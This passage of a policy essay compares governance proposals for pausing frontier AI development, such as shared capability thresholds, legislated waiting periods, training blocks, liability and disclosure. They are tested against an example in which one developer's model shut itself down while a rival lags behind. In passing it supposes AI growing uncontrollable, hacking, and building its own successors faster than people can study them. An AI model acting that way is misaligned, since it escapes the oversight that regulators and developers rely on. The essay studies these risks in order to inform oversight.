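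### Shared thresholds

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different plan. They want limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities, and those limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before going past each threshold. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their argument that shared standards let progress continue without putting more cautious companies "at a competitive disadvantage".

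Coordinated pausing makes the rival stop as soon as another company's model fails, while a shared threshold lets the rival keep working until it reaches the threshold. Suppose the companies in the example had set the threshold at the level of the model that shut down. The rival would catch up after three months and then have to wait, so the companies would be even when the developer finished its six-month study. Without the threshold, the developer would be three months behind by then.

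The rival would be allowed to catch up with the developer but not overtake it, so it should be more willing to agree to this than to a joint pause. The arrangement would also be compatible with Conitzer's assumption 1(d), which forbids stronger systems but not equally strong ones, as long as the threshold stayed where it was. But Altman and Brockman expect the limits to rise.

One proposal is to compare models using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time. Amodei called the measure a step towards a common standard, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a limit based mainly on perplexity could miss the ability that caused the shutdown.

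The first safety check would assess how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the plan doesn't set the first threshold or specify what evidence would be enough to pass it. The plan also doesn't specify who would review that evidence or who could order a pause. Until companies settle these questions, the developer in the example can't count on its rival to stop at any point.

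### Who would write the standards?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may settle some of them. They plan to set up a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers aren't among its planned founders. The new body might make no difference if the rival in the example were Meta, whose chief executive has rejected a coordinated slowdown.

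Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, shares David Sacks's suspicion that Amodei's plan for legislation would let the largest companies write the rules. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let those companies "close the club behind them". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had tried to answer such fears in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He wants safety requirements to cover the handful of well-funded companies that build the most capable systems, not start-ups or small developers.

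This protects small companies while they stay small. But a newcomer that reached the frontier would face a test that its established rivals had designed and already passed. A public body could reduce the problem by setting the test itself. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute offers to help write best practice that could later inform formal standards, though it isn't trying to make any of it compulsory.

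The suspicion applies less to a rule that requires the leading companies to stop, because those behind them could keep catching up until they reached the limit.

### Amodei's plan for enforcement

Amodei published his own plan a few hours before OpenAI's. His plan relies on law, whereas Altman and Brockman's gives governments no particular role. He thinks self-regulation isn't enough because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests five elements for legislation that would apply only to frontier developers.

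- **Risk assessment:** Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- **Testing:** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as hacking and loss of control. Regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier developer would have to give outside evaluators access close to that of an employee.
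- **A waiting period:** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a much more capable model to improve the next generation, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- **Capability thresholds:** Regulators could block training or deployment if a model reached a certain level without matching improvements in safety.

A qualified agency would set the thresholds. Amodei gives no figures for them, but he prefers them to limits on computing power. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that regulators would have to follow a clear procedure to block a model.

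The waiting period is meant to stop AI from building its own successors faster than people can study them. In the example, the developer couldn't use the model that shut down to help build the next one for up to three months. The rival would face the same wait when it had a comparable model. Since the rule wouldn't give either company an advantage, the developer could accept it without much fear. But the developer could still restart the model for other work and begin training a stronger one with help from older models. Unless the agency extends the wait, the engineers would get at most three of the six months they need.

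Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks such waits are far too short. Anthropic is already trying one of 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where nobody can stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days. By the same arithmetic, legal waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, which falls within the extra year or two that Amodei believes would greatly reduce the danger. But Häggström thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate. With three, the legal waits would add only six to nine months. He also assumes, generously, that developers make no other progress while they wait.

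In the example, the power to block training would help more, because a regulator could stop both companies from building anything stronger until the study was finished. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, doubt that regulators could use that power well. Nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so the two fear that companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports.

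If an AI shut itself down, the regulator wouldn't have to predict which model was dangerous before acting, because the law could treat the shutdown as grounds for blocking stronger models. The companies would then have to show that it was safe to continue. The regulator would still have to judge their evidence, and could get that wrong.

Mowshowitz is also unsure how the tests and audits would be enforced. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's law and kept its own separate policy, and he expects companies could game a required risk report if they wanted to. Embedded evaluators might notice this, but he finds that companies haven't given them all the promised access, partly to protect trade secrets.

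Congress and the president would have to agree to the plan, and some people doubt that Anthropic really wants it. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, points out that the only federal bill the company has supported was its own draft, which would have made it very hard to block a dangerous model. Amodei now promises to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing this by writing the bill Amodei describes and asking whether Anthropic supports it.

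Le Pogam also objects that the plan depends on a regulator, but nobody has ensured that the regulator would be trustworthy. That is a good reason for clear procedures and a right to go to court. But without a regulator, the decision goes back to the developer, who has more to gain from a restart.

### Foreign and secret projects

If the rival in the example is Chinese, an American law won't stop it. Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are at most six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones in most cases. If American developers had to wait 90 days for each generation and Chinese developers didn't, that lead would disappear after two to four generations, assuming both otherwise kept the same pace.

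Amodei would protect the lead by controlling exports of advanced chips and restricting China's remote use of data centres. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes and that the United States has enough ways to hold China back. But these measures could make a joint stop harder, because a government that sees a slowdown as a trick to keep it behind is unlikely to join one. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

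Embedded evaluators could help uncover a secret project inside a company, because staff, computing bills and training records are hard to hide from someone who works there. They couldn't find a project that a foreign government ran in its own data centres. Amodei's plan includes agreements with authoritarian states, but he accepts that their compliance would be hard to check. Rules for known companies could still be useful despite secret projects, because the developer in the example is worried about a rival it already knows.

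### Making the race less valuable

Another approach leaves the developer free to restart but makes restarting less attractive. Legal liability does this by making a company pay for the harm it causes. Damages fall only on the company at fault, so they don't cancel out as the shared catastrophe does in Tan's model.

Amodei wants to keep existing liability rules, and he doesn't think complying with AI regulations should protect a careless company from being sued. Nobody in the example could sue over the shutdown itself. But if the developer restarted and its next model caused harm, the victims could cite the shutdown as proof that the company had known of the danger. This might make the company's lawyers more cautious, but it might also tempt the company to keep the shutdown secret, so liability works better alongside a duty to report.

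In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy for disasters too costly for a company to pay for. When an AI causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. This rule would have made break-ins like those of 2026 more expensive, but it would not apply to a self-shutdown.

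Rivals would lose less by coming second if they shared the prize, so they would have less reason to hurry. They could share it by owning shares in each other or pooling some of their profits. Companies only a few months apart might agree to this in advance, since none could be sure of winning.

Once a company is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to share its profits. Antitrust law would also be a serious problem, because rivals that pool their profits have less reason to compete on price. Google already owns shares in Anthropic but has kept releasing stronger models of its own, so a small stake evidently isn't enough to make a company stop. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits for the benefit of humanity. That would make winning less valuable, but it wouldn't help a rival that came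 second.

A delay may also cost less than developers fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced that he had postponed the company's next training run, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have been reacting to something else, such as his remark that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software. Mynavi News links that remark to a fall in several software companies' shares. Still, there was no sign that the delay hurt Anthropic's share price.

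### Letting rivals see each other

In the example, the developer knows that its rival is three months behind. Real developers have to guess how far behind their rivals are, because each keeps its best models secret. A developer that can't track its rival's progress may restart at once in case the rival is closer than it seems. If it could track that progress, it could stay stopped for most of the three months and restart only when the rival had nearly caught up.

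Altman has complained that AI companies know too little about one another's development practices, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In September, 22 scientists and other experts, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked governments to place auditors inside frontier companies. As an example of what disclosures about these practices can reveal, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that its own systems did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% over five months.

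A rival that reads a figure like this may speed up, and the rival in the example might also treat news of the shutdown as an opportunity. Companies could limit both effects by having an auditor disclose only how capable each company's best model is and whether training is running, without revealing how the company built it.

### Which proposals would change the decision?

The table assumes that the rival is American and that each proposal is the only one in force.

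| Proposal | Who must agree | Who could check | What the developer would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions set in advance | The developer | The public, if the company reports honestly | Wait until the rival comes close |
| Safety case for training | The developer | Its own executives, or an outside reviewer | Harden the sandbox and restart |
| Outside decision on restarting | The developer, or lawmakers | The outsider | Stay stopped, but fall behind |
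| Coordinated pause | Both companies, and probably a government | A shared auditor | Stay stopped and keep its lead |
| Shared threshold | Both companies | A standards body or shared auditor | Finish the study and accept a tie |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Lawmakers | A regulator and embedded evaluators | Restart, but delay using the model to build its successor |
| Government power to block training | Lawmakers | A regulator | Stay stopped if the regulator blocks both companies |
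| Liability | Nobody new, since courts already apply it | Courts, after harm occurs | Restart with more care |
| Prize-sharing | Both companies, and probably a government | Auditors of the companies' accounts | Perhaps wait, if its share is large enough |
| Disclosure | Both companies, or lawmakers | Embedded evaluators | Wait until the rival comes close |

Only a coordinated pause, a shared threshold or a government block on both companies would give the developer the six months it needs without letting its rival overtake it. The shared threshold would require the least from the rival, so it may be the easiest of the three to agree on. But the companies would have to agree on it before the shutdown, while neither knew whose model would trigger it. By early December 2026, they had a proposal that set no threshold and a plan to create a standards body.
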